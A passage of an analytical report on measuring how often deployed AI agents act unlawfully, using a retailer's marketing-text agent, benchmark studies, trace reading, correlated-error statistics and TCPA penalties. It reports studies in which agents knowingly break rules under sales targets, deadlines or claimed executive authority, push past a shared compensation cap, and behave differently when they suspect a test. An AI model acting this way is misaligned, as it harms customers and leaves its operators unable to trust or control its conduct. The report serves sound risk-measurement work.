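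Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and here it is 0.70. The estimate of t is 2.5% if both lawyers have to mark an action and 4.5% if one is enough, a gap almost as wide as the sampling interval. The lawyers can narrow the gap by discussing the disputed cases, writing down how to treat each kind and labeling a fresh sample.

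Even simpler labels produce a lot of disagreement. Stein had 14 people with advanced degrees in machine learning label 100 tools each, and their kappa was only 0.32 on what kind of work a tool served.

Both lawyers can also miss the same rule. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches. The same method here multiplies the lawyers' two counts and divides by the overlap, so 30 × 40 ÷ 25 gives 48 actions that touch a rule, three more than the lawyers found between them. The method assumes that every action a lawyer marked does touch a rule and that the two lawyers' oversights are unrelated. Two lawyers with similar training will probably both overlook an obscure state regulation, so the true number is likely to be higher than 48.

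The US Department of Labor's lawyers overlooked about one in six of the known provisions in their own field. If the retailer's lawyers missed the same share, a measured t of 3% would mean a true t of 3.6%, or 60 more rule-touching actions a month. Software won't necessarily catch what they miss, since the detector that Li and Xu built for sensitive data in tool calls found between 43% and 70% of the items, depending on the category. A research tool that reports too many rules, as Westlaw AI did, could be more useful, because a lawyer could search its lists for rules missing from the inventory.

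Overlooked rules may increase violations by a far larger percentage than they increase the touch rate, because the agent probably doesn't check rules that the retailer's lawyers don't know about. If 23% of the 60 extra actions were unlawful, the same share as for the texts the agent sends unchecked, they would add about 14 violations a month to the 15 already in the estimate.

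## Measuring how often agents act unlawfully

The retailer needs the unlawful-act rate u as well as the touch rate. The running example assumed that u was 5%. Tests made of legal questions help estimate only one part of u, the wrong-permission rate e.

Since 2025, several research groups have tested conduct directly by giving agents a task and tools and recording what the agents do. Most report unlawful shares far above 5%, but the retailer can't use any of those shares as u, because the testers gave the agent an unlawful option every time. The tests can still show what makes agents break rules, and with some adjustment they can inform each rate in the formula.

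### Lawful and unlawful ways to do the same task

*EU-Agent-Bench* tested agents on harmless requests that they could carry out lawfully or unlawfully, much as the retailer's agent could send a promotion to its whole contact list or only to customers who had agreed to receive it. The developers wrote 60 requests by hand, reworded them to make 600, and ran each one ten times on seven models. A run counted as unlawful if the agent passed any unlawful value to a tool. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the seven, stayed within the law in 55% of runs, and Qwen3 14B, the worst, in 38%. The margins of error are about nine points, so the order of the models in between is uncertain.

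Putting the regulations into the prompt helped only slightly. The developers call the gain negligible in their results but describe the regulatory text as helpful in their conclusion. They tested this only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the experiment was too small to rule out a modest gain.

The score covers only the agent's first response, and the developers dropped every run in which the agent did not call the tool they were watching. In the worst category, only about 30% of the runs on reworded requests remained. The developers would presumably have dropped a run in which the agent stopped to ask whether the customers had consented, so the remaining runs may overrepresent agents that act without hesitating.

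The copyright test mentioned earlier has a cleaner design. In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) asked 11 models to choose one picture from a folder of 200 photographs for a hiking website, T-shirts and caps, or the cover of an investor presentation. Half the photographs were free to use because they were made by the US National Park Service, and half belonged to a stock-photo company. Hui and colleagues matched the two halves for subject and visual quality and excluded pictures with visible watermarks, so the reliable way to tell them apart was to open a file's license data. A suitable free picture was always available. Each model did 240 runs for every combination of task and instruction.

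When the request didn't mention copyright, Claude 4.5 Opus, the most compliant model, chose a restricted picture in about 38% of runs. Llama 4 Scout did so in about 50%, the rate expected from random choice. Adding a sentence that asked for images usable under US copyright law cut the rate to between 10% and 18% for the proprietary models and between 18% and 25% for the open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published. The agents could evidently find and understand the license data, but often didn't use it unless the request mentioned copyright.

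People behaved similarly when Hui and colleagues gave the same tasks to 176 online participants who had no legal training and did not know that the study concerned copyright. With the neutral request, 36% chose a restricted picture. With the reminder, between 0% and 7% did, depending on the task. Each task's figure with the reminder appears to rest on only about 15 people, too few to show that people respond to a reminder far better than agents do. Pooled over the three tasks, roughly one of 44 reminded participants broke the rule, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 12%. The best models, at about 10%, may therefore not be much worse than people.

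Which comparison a firm should make depends on whom the agent replaces. An agent that nobody has told about the law does about as well as an untrained person in the same position. A clerk trained in marketing rules is closer to the reminded group, and every model looked worse against that group.

Some users told the agent not to worry about copyright. The open-weight models then chose restricted pictures more often than under the neutral request, in 52% to 67% of runs. Every proprietary model chose them less often, and Claude 4.5 Opus fell from 38% to about 21%. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of copyright, even a dismissive one, may prompt the proprietary models to comply with it. If so, a firm that runs such a model faces less risk when a manager tells it to ignore the opt-out list than when the manager never mentions the list.

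Access to web search raised the violation rate for several models under the neutral request. Gemini 3 Flash's rate went from about 42% to 50%, and most others rose by three to eight points. Hui and colleagues suspect that the search results distracted the agents from the license data or offered them more attractive pictures. With the copyright reminder, search lowered the rates by a point or two. Searching a collection of statutes improves legal answers, but a general search tool mostly gives an agent more options, and the agent won't use it to look up the law unless it is already considering the law.

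### Knowing a rule and following it

A model may recognize a violation when someone describes it and still commit it during a task. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) shows this most directly. The study placed eight models in five simulated jobs, such as managing a fund or setting wages, and compared the agents' actions with limits drawn mostly from real regulation. One limit capped how much of a fund may sit in a single asset. All eight models refused every time the user asked for a trade that broke the cap. When the user only set a target for returns, without mentioning the cap, two models broke it in more than 90% of cases and two others in more than 30%. The retailer's agent is in a similar position, since it has a sales target and nobody asks it to break a rule.

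Across all 828 cases, the share of unlawful or otherwise prohibited actions ranged from 8.5% for GLM-5 to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. It was between 10% and 30% in cases where nobody requested or pressed for a violation. These figures include deception, discrimination and misuse of private data, and not every such act would be illegal everywhere. Ling and colleagues excluded cases in which the agent did nothing, which suits an estimate of u because u concerns actions taken, provided that the firm also excludes the tasks its agent declines.

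Ling and colleagues then ran the agents for 30 consecutive periods, with a memory of earlier periods, and raised the performance target every ten periods. A control group kept the original target. In the fund-management job, no model broke the cap in the first ten periods. The next target was too high to reach with lawful trades, and seven of the eight models immediately began breaking the cap in 90% to 100% of decisions. The control group never broke the cap.

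Wages followed a similar pattern. When the cost target fell to 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320, five models began paying less than the minimum in 47% to 100% of decisions. The other three kept to the law. In a third job, setting prices on a platform, raising the target had no effect on seven of the models. The change was sudden partly because the target moved in steps. Even so, GPT-5.4, which had violated a rule in just 0.3% of the one-off fund-management cases, broke the cap in every decision once it could not lawfully meet the target. Testing it only on the one-off cases would not have warned a firm of this.

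The retailer could create the same conditions without noticing. Of the 300 texts its agent considers in a month, 69 (23%) would break a rule if sent, which leaves 231 lawful ones. The agent can meet a target of 200 with lawful texts alone. If a manager raises the target to 250, the agent can reach it only by sending at least 19 unlawful texts, more than the 15 a month in the running example.

The override rate k covers only rules that the agent has understood, so it is hard to isolate in tests where the agent may never have thought of the rule. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) comes closer by writing the rule into the agent's instructions. Twelve models, each acting as a company's purchasing assistant, had to recommend a supplier. A state regulation on environmental certificates covered purchases over $1,000, and certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much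 as the others. Compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across the models.

That range overstates how often the models knowingly broke a rule. Okamoto and colleagues averaged over three wordings, which told agents that the regulation required certified suppliers, only that a regulation covering such purchases existed, or that certification was not mandatory. An agent that picked a cheap supplier under the last wording was not breaking any rule stated in its instructions. Under the first wording, with no mention of a penalty, ten of the twelve models recommended a certified supplier every time, and the other two did so in 96% and 83% of trials. So k can be close to zero when the instructions state the rule plainly and nothing encourages the agent to break it.

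When models given the same command were also told that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance dropped from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4's from 100% to 48%, although five models still complied every time. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centers, where more parents came late after the centers introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. A firm that tries to deter its agent by telling it the cost of violations may get more of them if the cost is low.

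Deadlines had a stronger effect. Under the vaguer wording with the small fine, no model complied more than 9% of the time once an employee said the purchase was urgent. Okamoto and colleagues then added a standing instruction to follow all laws whatever the user asked. Qwen 3.5 Flash returned to 100% compliance, but the other eleven models complied between 0% and 45% of the time. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so comparisons between models are rough, but the overall drop is too large to be chance.

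In *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of pressure on a larger scale. They turned 847 rules from privacy laws, the AI Act, security standards and company policies into 4,128 scenarios. Without pressure, six models scored between 94% and 99% for compliance. A message that claimed an executive's authority lowered the score by 49 points on average, and an urgent deadline lowered it by 35. When a task combined both, the scores of twelve models fell to between 18% and 52%, and the agents still finished more than 80% of their tasks. The size of the drop matters more here than the exact scores, because the scores weight violations by severity instead of giving the share of compliant runs, and many of the rules are not laws.

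How a firm assembles its agent also affects the results. In the same high-pressure scenarios, GPT-4o scored 72% as a single agent that reasoned before each step and 38.5% as part of a team in which a coordinator handed out the work. Zhao and colleagues think that each agent in the team attended to its own piece and none considered the whole rule. A retailer should therefore test the system it actually runs, since the rate for the underlying model could be very different.

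### Turning a rate under temptation into u

Testers want to observe many violations cheaply, so they make an unlawful choice available in every run. In the retailer's ordinary work, 77% of the texts would be lawful even if the agent ignored the law completely, because the customer has consented and the hour is fine. The unlawful-act rate is therefore the product of two shares:

u = (share of rule-touching actions that would be unlawful if the agent ignored the law) × (share of those that it carries out anyway)

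The second factor, the go-ahead rate, is the one that a test of conduct can help estimate. In the running example, 69 of the 300 texts (23%) would be unlawful, and the agent sends 15 of them, so the go-ahead rate is 22%. Multiplying 23% by 22% gives back the 5%.

The copyright test makes the conversion easy because half the pictures were restricted, so an agent that ignored copyright would choose a restricted one about 50% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus chose a restricted picture 38% of the time, 77% as often as if it had ignored copyright. The table applies the resulting go-ahead rates to the retailer's 300 texts and compares the results with what the retailer would get by using the published rate as u.

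| Who chose | Request | Restricted picture chosen | Unlawful texts if entered as u | Go-ahead rate | Unlawful texts after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | neutral | 38.3% | 115 | 77% | 53 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | copyright reminder | 10.8% | 32 | 22% | 15 |
| Llama 4 Scout | neutral | 50.0% | 150 | 100% | 69 |
| Llama 4 Scout | copyright reminder | 24.6% | 74 | 49% | 34 |
| Human participants | neutral | 36.3% | 109 | 73% | 50 |
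| Human participants | copyright reminder | 2.2% | 7 | 4% | 3 |

The unadjusted figures are more than twice as high as they should be, because half of the test's pictures were off limits and only 23% of the retailer's texts are. Claude with a reminder would send 15 texts, which matches the example by coincidence. Without a reminder it would send 53, so the example rests on an unstated assumption that someone has told the agent to follow the law.

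The adjusted figures are still rough. Checking one customer record for an opt-out is easier than checking the license data of 200 photographs, and an agent may be more or less likely to break the law to send a marketing text than to use a good picture. The models date from 2025, and none of the tests described here covers the newest ones. The results of the other tests can't be converted this way without more information. *EU-Agent-Bench*, for instance, doesn't report how often an agent that ignored the law would have chosen a lawful value by chance.

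A second correction accounts for how strong the temptation is, as opposed to how often it arises. Suppose the retailer's agent has a go-ahead rate of 22% in most months, but in the last month of each quarter it can no longer meet its sales target lawfully. If the go-ahead rate then rises to 90%, as the violation rate did for most models in the fund-management job, the agent sends 62 unlawful texts that month. The average over the quarter is 31 a month, about twice the original estimate. Two-thirds of the quarter's violations come from its last month, so a test run in an ordinary week would miss them.

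The retailer should therefore estimate a separate go-ahead rate for each working condition it expects, such as routine campaigns, urgent requests and orders that cite a manager's approval. It should then weight each rate by that condition's share of the texts, which it can find in its message history. Changing these conditions is also the easiest way to reduce the risk, because the retailer sets the targets and deadlines itself.

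### Reading traces for q, b, e and k

The go-ahead rate gives u but not its causes, which the retailer needs to know to choose a remedy. For example, better retrieval lowers only e, while a reminder mostly raises q. The evidence of the causes is in the agent's trace, the record of its tool calls, its final action, and its intermediate reasoning where the system keeps it.

Hui and colleagues read 100 traces in which GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus or Qwen-3VL had chosen a restricted picture. In about 45%, the agent never opened the license data and submitted the picture because it suited the task. In about 25%, the agent saw the restriction and still submitted the picture. Some of these agents assumed that the user must already have the rights because the picture was in the project folder, and others read so many files that they lost track of which were restricted. In only about 10% did the agent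 recognize the risk and put the user's wishes first. The remaining 20% were miscellaneous errors, such as reasoning about a file that didn't exist.

These categories fit the formula fairly well. The first is unchecked action, which counts toward (1 − q)b. Agents that assumed a license or forgot a restriction wrongly believed they were free to act, so they count toward e, even though some of them had read the notice correctly. Only the 10% are clear overrides and count toward k. Most of these violations look more like carelessness than deliberate disregard, despite the finding that agents put the task ahead of copyright law.

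The traces also allow a rough estimate of q. If the proportions hold for Claude 4.5 Opus under the neutral request, unchecked runs account for 45% of its 38% violation rate, or 17 percentage points. An unchecked choice is unlawful half the time, so about 34% of all runs must have been unchecked, and q is about 66%. Dividing the other categories' percentage points by 66% gives an e of about 14% and a k of about 6%.

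This calculation illustrates the method but doesn't measure Claude, because the 100 traces mix three models and several instructions. Hui and colleagues also say that agents rarely opened the license data unless reminded, which would put q well below 66%. They could have settled the matter by reading lawful runs as well. A sample of violations alone can't give q, because it leaves out agents that failed to check but picked a free picture by luck.

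The retailer should therefore draw its sample from all actions covered by a legal rule, whether lawful or not. For each text, the log shows whether the agent opened the customer's consent record and the relevant rule before sending. If the agent checked the hour but not the opt-out list, and the text broke the opt-out rule, the text should count as unchecked. A lawyer then marks each text as lawful or unlawful, and b is the share of unchecked texts that are unlawful.

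Violations are so few that k is hard to estimate from ordinary texts. A full month's 300 texts would contain about three overrides among the 270 checked ones, which is compatible with a k anywhere from 0.2% to 3.2%. The retailer can estimate k much more precisely from the unlawful test texts it writes to measure its miss rate. If it ran 500 of them through the agent, it would expect about 109 to go out: 50 unchecked, 39 wrongly permitted and 20 overridden. Twenty overrides among 450 checked texts is 4.4%. Multiplying this by 23%, as for e, gives a k of 1.0%, with a range of about 0.6% to 1.6%.

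If these test requests mention consent or the law, the agent will probably check more often than it does at work, as the reminded models did, and the estimate of q will be too high. Similarly, Okamoto and colleagues set their purchasing task in an ordinary workplace chat so that the models would be less likely to recognize a test and behave better than usual.

Separating k from the other rates also requires some trust in the agent's stated reasons. In 96% of the 6,743 violations that Okamoto and colleagues classified, the agent mentioned the regulation before making a recommendation that violated it. This is encouraging for people who read traces, but the figure includes many runs in which an employee pressed for an exception, which gives the agent something to explain. In the basic runs without such pressure, between 7% and 27% of each model's violations didn't mention the rule, although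 it was always in the instructions. Someone reading those traces could easily conclude that the agent had never considered the law. Mistral Small and Qwen 3.5 Flash were among the four models that followed the rule most often, but they had the highest share of violations that didn't mention it.

The retailer can check doubtful cases by showing the agent the same text in a fresh session and asking whether sending it would be lawful. If the agent looked up the rule and the customer's record before sending and now answers correctly, the violation was probably an override. A wrong answer after the same lookup suggests a misreading, which belongs under e. If the log shows no lookup, the violation counts as unchecked whatever the agent answers now, because the question prompts it to consider the rule.

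## Adding up violations when errors are independent and when they repeat

The violation rate v describes an average month, but two retailers with the same average can have very different months. A retailer whose agent makes errors separately might send about 15 unlawful texts every month, while one whose agent's errors occur together might send none in most months and 300 in a bad one.

### The expected number and the chance of at least one

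The expected number of violations in N actions is

expected violations = N × v

For the retailer, the expected number of violations is 10,000 × 0.15% = 15 a month. The formula holds however the errors are related, because each action adds v to the expected total whether or not other actions are unlawful too.

The chance of at least one violation does depend on how the errors are related. If they are independent, one unlawful action makes another neither more nor less likely. Each action is lawful with probability 1 − v, and all N are lawful with probability (1 − v)^N, so

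chance of at least one violation = 1 − (1 − v)^N

If errors are independent, the retailer's chance of a month without a violation is 0.9985^10,000, or about one in three million. A first violation becomes more likely than not after 462 actions, about a day and a half of work.

The standard deviation measures how far a typical month lies from the average, and its square is the variance. In the running example only the 300 texts can be unlawful, so it is simpler to use n = 300 and the unlawful-act rate u = 5%. If errors are independent, the variance is n × u × (1 − u) = 14.25 and the standard deviation is 3.8. About 95% of months would have between 8 and 22 unlawful texts, and only about one month in 8,000 would have more than 30.

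### Errors that come in clusters

Suppose instead that the texts fall into clusters of m, such as the 15 texts that one rule governs. Let ρ be the correlation in lawfulness between two texts in the same cluster. At ρ = 0, the two are independent, and at ρ = 1, they are always both lawful or both unlawful.

The variance of a total is the sum of the variances of its parts plus the covariances between every part and every other. Each of the n texts has m − 1 partners in its cluster, and its covariance with each partner is ρu(1 − u). Therefore

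variance = n × u(1 − u) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The term in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance.

In the extreme case, the agent gets each of its twenty rules either right or wrong for the whole month. Each rule has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a wrong rule makes all 15 of its texts unlawful. The expected total is still 15, but ρ is 1, the design effect is 15 and the standard deviation is 14.6. All twenty rules are right in 36% of months, so the chance of any violation falls to 64%. The retailer has exactly 15 violations in 38% of months, 30 in 19%, and more than 30 in 7.5%.

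If a single rule governed all 300 texts, the agent would send no unlawful texts in 95% of months and 300 in the other 5%.

Both cases are extreme, because a misread rule seldom makes every text unlawful. Only 23% of the retailer's texts would break a rule if the agent ignored the law, so ignoring one rule for a month would cause three or four violations among its 15 texts. For u to remain 5%, the agent would have to ignore each rule with a probability of about 22%, which is the go-ahead rate. The correlation within a rule is then 0.19, and the results lie between independence and the extreme cases.

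| How errors occur | ρ | Expected violations | Chance of at least one | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| independently | 0 | 15 | over 99.99% | 3.8 | 0.01% |
| agent follows or ignores each rule all month; 23% of an ignored rule's texts are unlawful | 0.19 | 15 | 99% | 7.2 | 2.6% |
| agent has each rule right or wrong all month; all of a wrong rule's texts are unlawful | 1 | 15 | 64% | 14.6 | 7.5% |
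| one rule governs every text | 1 | 15 | 5% | 65.4 | 5% |

Correlation between errors doesn't change the average number of violations, but it lowers the chance of having any violation and makes months with very many violations more likely. A retailer that tracked only whether it had any violations would therefore wrongly conclude that an agent with correlated errors was safer.

A month without violations is also weaker evidence when errors are correlated. If errors are independent, 300 texts without a violation give 95% confidence that u is below 1%. If the agent applies each rule either always correctly or always incorrectly, the 300 texts count as only 20 independent observations (300 divided by the design effect), and u could be as high as 14% at the same confidence level.

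A longer period doesn't necessarily make the total more predictable either. If errors were independent, the retailer would expect 180 violations over a year, with a standard deviation of 13. But an agent that misreads a rule in January may well still misread it in December. If the agent's reading of each rule stayed right or wrong all year, each cluster would grow to 180 texts and the standard deviation to 175. The retailer would still have a 36% chance of no violations all year.

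Real rules also don't cover equal numbers of texts. Suppose one consent rule covers 110 texts and the other nineteen rules cover 10 each. For clusters of unequal size, m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the total number of texts, which here is 47 instead of 15. With ρ at 1, the standard deviation rises from 14.6 to 26, and the retailer has a 5% chance of at least 110 unlawful texts. It should therefore check the agent's reading of the most frequently used rules most carefully, even if the agent is no more likely to misread them than the others.

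### Estimating the correlation

A firm can estimate ρ from pairs of actions in the same cluster. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives the formula for the errors of two AI agents, and it works equally well for two actions by one agent:

ρ = (share of pairs in which both are unlawful − u²) ÷ (u × (1 − u))

Each of the retailer's 20 rules has 15 texts a month, which makes 2,100 monthly pairs within the same rule. The retailer would expect both texts to be unlawful in about 5 of these pairs if errors were independent, about 24 at a ρ of 0.19, and 105 at a ρ of 1. One month gives only a rough estimate, however, because there are only 20 rules. Even at a ρ of 1, more than a third of months would have no unlawful pairs.

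*EU-Agent-Bench* provides some data on how large ρ can be. Each cluster contains a request and its nine paraphrases, so m is 10. The paper reports two confidence intervals for each model, one that treats all the requests as independent and one that allows for the clusters. Dividing the second interval's width by the first's and squaring the result gives the design effect. Subtracting 1 from the design effect and dividing by 9 gives ρ.

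| Model | Standard interval (points wide) | Clustered interval (points wide) | Design effect | ρ between request averages | ρ between single runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 6.4 | 16.3 | 6.5 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.5 | 18.6 | 6.2 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Kimi K2 | 5.3 | 16.0 | 9.1 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.1 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 6.2 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
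| Qwen3 14B | 7.1 | 18.3 | 6.6 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The table leaves out Gemini 2.5 Flash because the benchmark lists the same interval for it in both columns, which is probably a mistake.

The higher correlations, from 0.57 to 0.90, are between averages over the ten runs of each request, and averaging removes much of the chance variation between runs. An agent at work acts once, so the correlation between single runs is more relevant. Multiplying ρ for the averages by their variance and dividing by p(1 − p), where p is the share of lawful runs, gives 0.39 to 0.52. These figures are approximate because they assume that all 600 requests counted equally despite the discarded runs.

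A ρ of 0.4 to 0.5 would give the retailer a standard deviation of about 10. The retailer's true ρ could be lower, since the benchmark always offers an unlawful option and some of its requests tempt an agent more than others. Most of the retailer's texts are lawful even when the agent ignores a rule, which is why ρ was only 0.19 when the agent ignored whole rules. But the benchmark suggests that an agent that handles a request unlawfully will often do so again when someone rewords it.

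Firms that run the same test item many times can become overconfident if they treat the results as independent. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compared two statistical models of language models' repeated judgments of the same items. The first assumed the judgments were independent, and the second allowed for correlation. On one benchmark, the first gave intervals about twelve times narrower than the second. The first also underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings tested, while the second underestimated it in 26.

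Correlated errors are at least easier to find in advance. The retailer faces a wide range of outcomes partly because it doesn't know which rules its agent has wrong. If the agent gets a rule wrong every time, a single unlawful test text for that rule will reveal the error, so twenty well-chosen texts could find all such mistakes before any customer received a message. A test that small would miss most independent errors, because the agent usually gets each rule right.

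Dividing the texts among several agents might not break up the clusters, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models also tend to make the same mistakes.

### Shared causes and contagion

Two unlawful actions can be correlated because they have the same cause or because the first leads to the second. An agent's misreading of a quiet-hours rule is a shared cause. It affects the first text of the month as much as the last, and stopping one text would not prevent another. Contagion occurs when one error makes later ones more likely. For example, an agent might text a customer without consent, record her as an active subscriber and then rely on that record when it texts her again.

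*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports evidence consistent with contagion in coding. When GPT-4 edited files through a tool called SWE-agent, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The first failure may not have caused the later ones, because a difficult file produces more failures at every attempt. To separate the two explanations, a tester can insert an error into an agent's history and compare its next action with what it does without the error. The retailer could test the same text in a fresh session and in one that already contains an unlawful text.

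Contagion also changes the average error rate. Suppose the agent sends all 300 texts in one long session, and each text is unlawful 3% of the time after a lawful text and 43% of the time after an unlawful one. In the long run 5% of texts are unlawful, so the total is again 15. But a tester who started a new session for each text would measure 3% and forecast only 9 violations. Tests such as *EU-Agent-Bench*, which score only an agent's first response, cannot detect this rise in the error rate within a session.

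The variation is smaller than with a misread rule. The correlation is 0.4 between neighboring texts, 0.16 between texts two places apart, and almost zero at ten places. The standard deviation is 5.8, compared with 3.8 for independent errors.

In this example, the agent recovers from an unlawful text by sending a lawful one next 57% of the time. If it recovered only 27% of the time, u would double to 10% even though first errors were no more common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which an error contaminates a run and may later cause it to fail. In that model, long-run survival depends mainly on how often the agent detects the error and recovers. An agent that has misread a rule can't recover this way, because it has no reason to think anything has gone wrong.

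The retailer can limit contagion by starting a new session for each campaign and by not letting the agent rely on consent records it wrote itself. Neither measure would help if the agent has misread a rule. The retailer can tell the two problems apart by looking at the order of the violations. Contagion produces short runs of violations that involve different rules, while a misread rule produces violations of that same rule throughout the month.

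### Does correlation make failure more likely?

If a task has T steps that each fail independently with probability ε, an agent completes all of them with probability (1 − ε)^T. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, claim that the chance of failing the task is exponentially worse than this when step failures are positively correlated. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks of different lengths and found that average success fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest.

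The upper bound that Khanal and colleagues give fails for a task with two steps. The probability that both steps succeed is 1 − 2ε plus the probability that both fail. Positive correlation makes it more likely that both fail, and therefore that both succeed. If ε is 5%, both steps succeed 90.25% of the time when failures are independent and 95% of the time when the steps always fail together. In the second case, their formula gives an upper bound of about 86%.

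The same holds for longer tasks when the correlation comes from a shared cause. Suppose half of all runs have no errors and the other half have a 10% error rate at every step. The average error rate is 5%, and 56% of runs complete 20 steps without an error, compared with 36% if every run had a 5% error rate. By Jensen's inequality, varying the error rate between runs around the same average can never lower the average of (1 − ε)^T. Contagion doesn't support the claim either, because it begins only after the first error and so cannot make that error more likely.

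Khanal and colleagues also cite a result that points the other way. In a test of customer-service agents, GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts and on all eight attempts at the same task 25% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, it would have succeeded on all eight only 2% of the time. Its successes clustered on certain tasks, probably because some were easy for it and others nearly impossible.

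Khanal and colleagues' evidence on task length is mixed. They point to Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 76% of short tasks and 22% of long ones. They treat long tasks as having about four times as many steps, which would give a 33% success rate if the steps were independent. But eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the same calculation predicts. On medium tasks, which they treat as twice as long as short ones, six did worse than predicted. The tasks also differ in more than length, and Khanal and colleagues note that some documents that take a person 45 to 60 minutes to process need only 4 to 8 tool calls. The models that did worse than predicted may have met harder steps.

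*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested independence more directly by giving agents the same pieces of work separately and in a chain. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the separate pieces on average. If failures were independent, it would complete 35% of chains of 20 pieces, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checked only the final piece of each chain and the earlier results that later work depended on. The paper also found that a model that handled the early pieces of a chain well tended to handle the later ones well.

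Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed more than 1,500 papers on long tasks and call independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law." They found departures from it in both directions. They think long runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet predict which will happen. In one example, a simulated vending-machine business, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed and rarely recovered. If the retailer's agent behaved like this, a few good months would be little help in predicting the size of a bad one.

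Khanal and colleagues are right about the number of errors, as opposed to the chance of having any. They show that when errors are correlated, the variance of the total includes a term that grows with the square of the number of steps. The same effect raises the retailer's standard deviation from 3.8 to 65 when one rule governs every text. To assess its legal risk, a firm needs the variance more than the chance of an error-free run, because an error-free run over thousands of actions is unlikely unless errors are very rare or strongly correlated.

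### Breaches that no single action commits

The formulas so far count unlawful actions one at a time. But some limits apply to a total, so several agents can exceed them together even though each stays within its own authority.

In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built a simulated company to test this. A customer contacted five agents in turn, one each for support, retention, billing, service recovery and escalation. Each agent could pay up to $20 in compensation without approval, but the employee handbook capped the total at $40 per customer per quarter. No software enforced the cap, and an agent had to search the company's documents to find it. The agents could look up earlier payments, but this took time they needed to meet their service targets. Paying the customer raised her satisfaction score, which counted toward some agents' targets.

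Ma and colleagues ran 60 episodes with ten models. The total exceeded the cap in 48, and in 47 of these every payment was within the paying agent's own limit. The share of episodes over the cap ranged from 33% to 100% across models, though each model had only six episodes. The total exceeded the cap in 22 of 30 episodes under mild pressure to meet targets and in 26 of 30 under strong pressure.

Missing information explains only part of this. In 69% of the episodes that exceeded the cap, the agent whose payment crossed it could already see the earlier total. In one episode, three agents had paid $15, $20 and $5, reaching the $40 cap. The billing agent saw that total and paid another $10. The service-recovery agent then saw a total of $50 and paid $15. Only one of the 48 agents whose payments crossed the cap explicitly acknowledged it, and few had searched for the policy.

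The 78% figure comes from a simulation in which the customer kept asking for money and concealed earlier payments, so it doesn't estimate how often this would happen in an ordinary business. The cap was also company policy, not law. After Ma and colleagues changed the workflow's controls, none of 20 new episodes exceeded the cap, although 20 episodes are too few to rule out a remaining rate as high as 14%.

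A legal limit on totals would work the same way. Suppose a hypothetical twenty-first rule allowed only one marketing text per customer per month. The retailer's agents choose recipients at random from 2,000 customers and don't check what the others have sent. About 21 of their 300 texts would go to someone who had already received one, adding to the 15 violations already in the estimate.

A lawyer reviewing each text separately would probably find nothing wrong with those 21, because each customer had consented and the texts were sent at a permitted hour. The lawyers who label the retailer's sample therefore need to see what each customer has already received from every agent, so they can count the second text as unlawful and include it in u.

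Even then, the retailer can't forecast these breaches by multiplying a fixed rate by the number of actions. If it doubled its texts to 600 without adding customers, the breaches would rise from about 21 to about 80, because each new text could go to the same customer as any earlier one. It should estimate these breaches separately by counting how many customers exceed the limit each month, and count again whenever it adds an agent or sends more texts.

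## Turning violations into legal exposure

The retailer's 15 unlawful texts a month could bring penalties, damages and other legal costs. This exposure depends on what the relevant law counts, whether it excuses honest mistakes, who has to pay, and how likely anyone is to bring a claim.

### What the law counts

The TCPA, the US law on marketing calls and texts, treats each unlawful call as a separate violation. For each one, the recipient can recover the greater of their actual loss or $500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Limits to Congress's Statutory Damages Authority* (2022). Courts can triple the award, raising $500 to $1,500, if the violation was willful or knowing. A text that breaks two rules, such as one sent at 11 pm to a customer who has opted out, may still count only once. In *Noviello v. Adam Wines Consulting, LLC* (2023), the Northern District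 of Texas quotes an appeals court's remark that several courts had allowed recovery only per call.

The $500 figure is less certain for texts than for recorded calls. It is the minimum under the part of the Act that covers recorded voices and automatic dialing. Under the part that covers do-not-call requests and quiet hours, a person can sue only after more than one call in twelve months, and $500 is the maximum unless the court triples it.

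In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, held that the second part does not let people sue over texts. One reason was that Congress passed the Act in 1991, before anyone had sent a text message (Steptoe's *Seventh Circuit Issues First-in-the-Nation Appellate Court Decision*). The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, had ruled in January that a text is a "call" under the first part because it is an attempt to communicate by telephone (JD Supra's *Ninth Circuit Holds that Texts Are "Calls" Under the TCPA*). A federal court in Pennsylvania extended that view to the do-not-call rules in June, according to Fox Rothschild's *Courts Divided Over Whether Text Messages Are Telephone Calls Under TCPA*. The law firm Troutman (2026) thinks the Supreme Court will probably take up the question.

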